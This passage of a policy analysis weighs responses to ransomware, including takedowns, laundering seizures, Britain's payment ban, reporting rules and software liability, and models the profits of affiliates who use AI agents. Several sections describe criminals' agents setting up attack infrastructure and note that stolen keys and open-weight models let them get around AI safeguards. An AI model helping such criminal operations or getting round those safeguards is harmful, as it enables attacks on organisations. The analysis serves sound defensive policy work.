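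It is too early to tell how well the operation worked, because even a takedown with no lasting effect might still look like a success after three weeks.

In June, the FBI, Europol and others seized the web address of AudiA6, a service that laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware criminals, and arrested suspects (Palmer 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). A ransomware affiliate can replace a lost server in an afternoon, but must trust a launderer with the whole payment. Closing one launderer may therefore harm the ransomware business more than closing a malware service, unless plenty of other launderers offer the same terms.

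Police have also dismantled whole groups. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* describes the takedown of KillSec, which had carried out almost 1,000 attacks and whose main operator was 16. It took authorities from nine countries to stop the group, and its affiliates could easily have joined another ransomware brand.

### Whether agents make services easier to replace

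Rebuilding a service after a takedown is mostly server administration. In slides for the booter study, Collier and colleagues advise police to target the people who manage the servers, because few others with the technical skills want such tedious work. An AI agent that could do the work would remove much of the benefit of targeting them.

There is some evidence that agents can set up the infrastructure for attacks. The Midnight Blizzard group's agents chose and registered web addresses and set up the servers that sent its phishing emails. Hughes and colleagues point out that police disruption makes this work harder to automate. They found almost no forum discussion of using agents for it, but their data predates the agents of late 2026.

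If a police takedown keeps a criminal service offline for six weeks, the service loses about 12% of its trading year. If AI agents cut the interruption to two weeks, it loses about 4%. Police would then need 13 takedowns, instead of four or five, to keep the service offline for half the year. Each takedown takes months of work in several countries, so this would be a serious setback for police.

But the booter's return in three days suggests that rebuilding was already quick for anyone who had prepared. Attacks stayed down for longer than three days, perhaps because customers had to find the service again and decide whether to trust it. Agents can do little about that trust, and they can't free an arrested operator or recover seized money.

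Agents may make policing harder by reducing criminals' need for shared services. If a criminal's own agents can find a way into a network and write the malware, police can no longer disrupt hundreds of criminals by seizing one seller's servers. But criminals who run a program such as Cairn on their own machines still need a model, so AI companies and resellers of stolen keys become more important places to disrupt them.

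### Britain's payment ban

Ransom payments are the most sensitive part of an affiliate's business, and governments can reduce them. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will form part of the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law.

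*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government won't publish a list of the infrastructure companies covered by the ban, so attackers may not know which victims it applies to. Experts also doubt that the ban will affect which victims attackers choose, because most attacks are opportunistic.

This objection is stronger for an obscure electricity supplier than for a school, which anyone can recognise. A broker who finds that a stolen password opens a council's network can look for a different buyer or discard the password. An affiliate who expects no ransom has no reason to spend $2,814 on the attempt.

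When attackers can't tell which victims the ban covers, it lowers the expected profit from every attempt. In the middle case above, where a quarter of victims pay, the affiliate makes $3,666 per attempt. If the ban covered a tenth of victims and they all obeyed, the payment rate would fall to 22.5% and the profit to $3,018. The ban would have to cover about 21% of victims to cancel the affiliate's whole gain from using agents. A British ban on part of the economy covers a much smaller share of the world's victims.

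The cost of the ban on ransom payments falls on the organisations that still get attacked. If paying $60,000 would save a council $200,000 of rebuilding, the ban costs it $140,000. The benefit goes to organisations that criminals leave alone because of the ban, though those organisations won't know they benefited. The government promises £90 million to support the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban doesn't cover. Schools and hospitals, which will no longer be able to pay, have a greater need for tested backups.

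The British government has dropped a plan to make victims outside the ban tell officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions. Paying a sanctioned criminal is already illegal in Britain. The country has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but the authorities didn't open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026.

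### Reporting rules

The same British plan would require medium and large organisations to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. The American rule is also unfinished. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, more than a year after its legal deadline. It would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

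Reporting an intrusion can warn the next victim and help police connect cases, even though it doesn't stop the intrusion being reported. In the September campaign, agents broke into nearly five companies a day. Even if every victim had noticed at once but waited until the 72-hour limit to report, the attacker would have reached about 14 more companies before the first report arrived. When attackers move this fast, a short early warning would be more useful than a complete account three days later.

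Reporting is cheap for most firms. If Harbour Ceramics spent 20 hours on the two British reports, at $50 an hour, and had a 3% chance of an attack each year, reporting would cost it an average of $30 a year. The burden is greater for utilities. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one incident can require reports to several American agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants each reporting duty tied to a public purpose, which would help show which duties are worth keeping.

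Better reports would also improve the evidence on payments, which currently comes from surveys, insurers and the criminals' own lists. They would reveal less about attackers' use of AI, because victims rarely see it. Britain's rule would presumably exempt Penfold, so the figures could leave out the firms that agents make worth attacking for the first time.

### Making software companies pay

Software liability would make software companies pay for harm caused by flaws they should have prevented. This is appealing because the maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Software flaws caused 38% of Coalition's ransomware cases. If they also caused 38% of Penfold's expected loss of $932 a year, and safer products prevented a tenth of the loss from flaws, Penfold would save about $35 a year. That is too little for Penfold to pay a developer to fix anything, but 10,000 similar firms would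 together save about $354,000 a year.

A software maker held liable for intrusions would bear the cost at first and pass much of it on in higher prices. Courts would also have to decide whether to blame the maker or a customer who ignored an update for months. Volunteers who give software away could not afford the same liability as a large manufacturer.

The law has moved furthest in the European Union, whose revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and was due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive compensates individuals, so it would be of little help to a company that lost a week's sales.

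### Comparing the measures

Each measure acts on a different part of the attacker's business:

| Measure | What it acts on | Who bears most of the cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, monitoring and bans | The cost and number of attempts | AI companies and honest users, including defenders | Stolen keys and open-weight models |
| Identity checks | The cost of replacing a banned account | Honest users | Stolen accounts |
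| Restricting the strongest models | How much of the work agents can do | Customers without access | Weaker models catch up |
| Seizing servers | The supply of tools and access | Taxpayers | Criminals rebuild, perhaps faster with agents |
| Closing launderers | Turning payments into spendable money | Taxpayers | Other launderers |
| Payment bans | The share of victims who pay | Victims who can't pay | Partial coverage and secret payments |
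| Reporting rules | How soon others learn of an attack | Reporting organisations | Slow reports and exempt firms |
| Software liability | The chance of getting in | Software makers and their customers | Old products and unpatched systems |

The profit formula suggests that, in the middle case, a one-fifth cut in the chance of reaching anything valuable, the share of victims who pay, or the criminals' take would cost the affiliate roughly $1,296 an attempt. AI safeguards good enough to make affiliates give up agents altogether would cost them roughly $1,386 an attempt. A perfect AI safeguard would therefore be worth only a little more than a moderately successful payment ban, one that cut the share of victims who pay by a fifth.

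But the number of attempts matters too. An affiliate whose agents do 60% of the work can make 25 attempts in the time that ten used to take, for a total profit of $91,650. A payment ban that cut the payment rate by a fifth would reduce that to $59,250. If safeguards instead pushed the affiliate onto an open-weight model that did only 30% of the work, the affiliate could make about 14 attempts, for a total profit of roughly $42,500. On these assumptions, even imperfect safeguards reduce profit more than the payment ban does, as long as open-weight models remain that far behind. The ban would still reduce profit after those models caught up.
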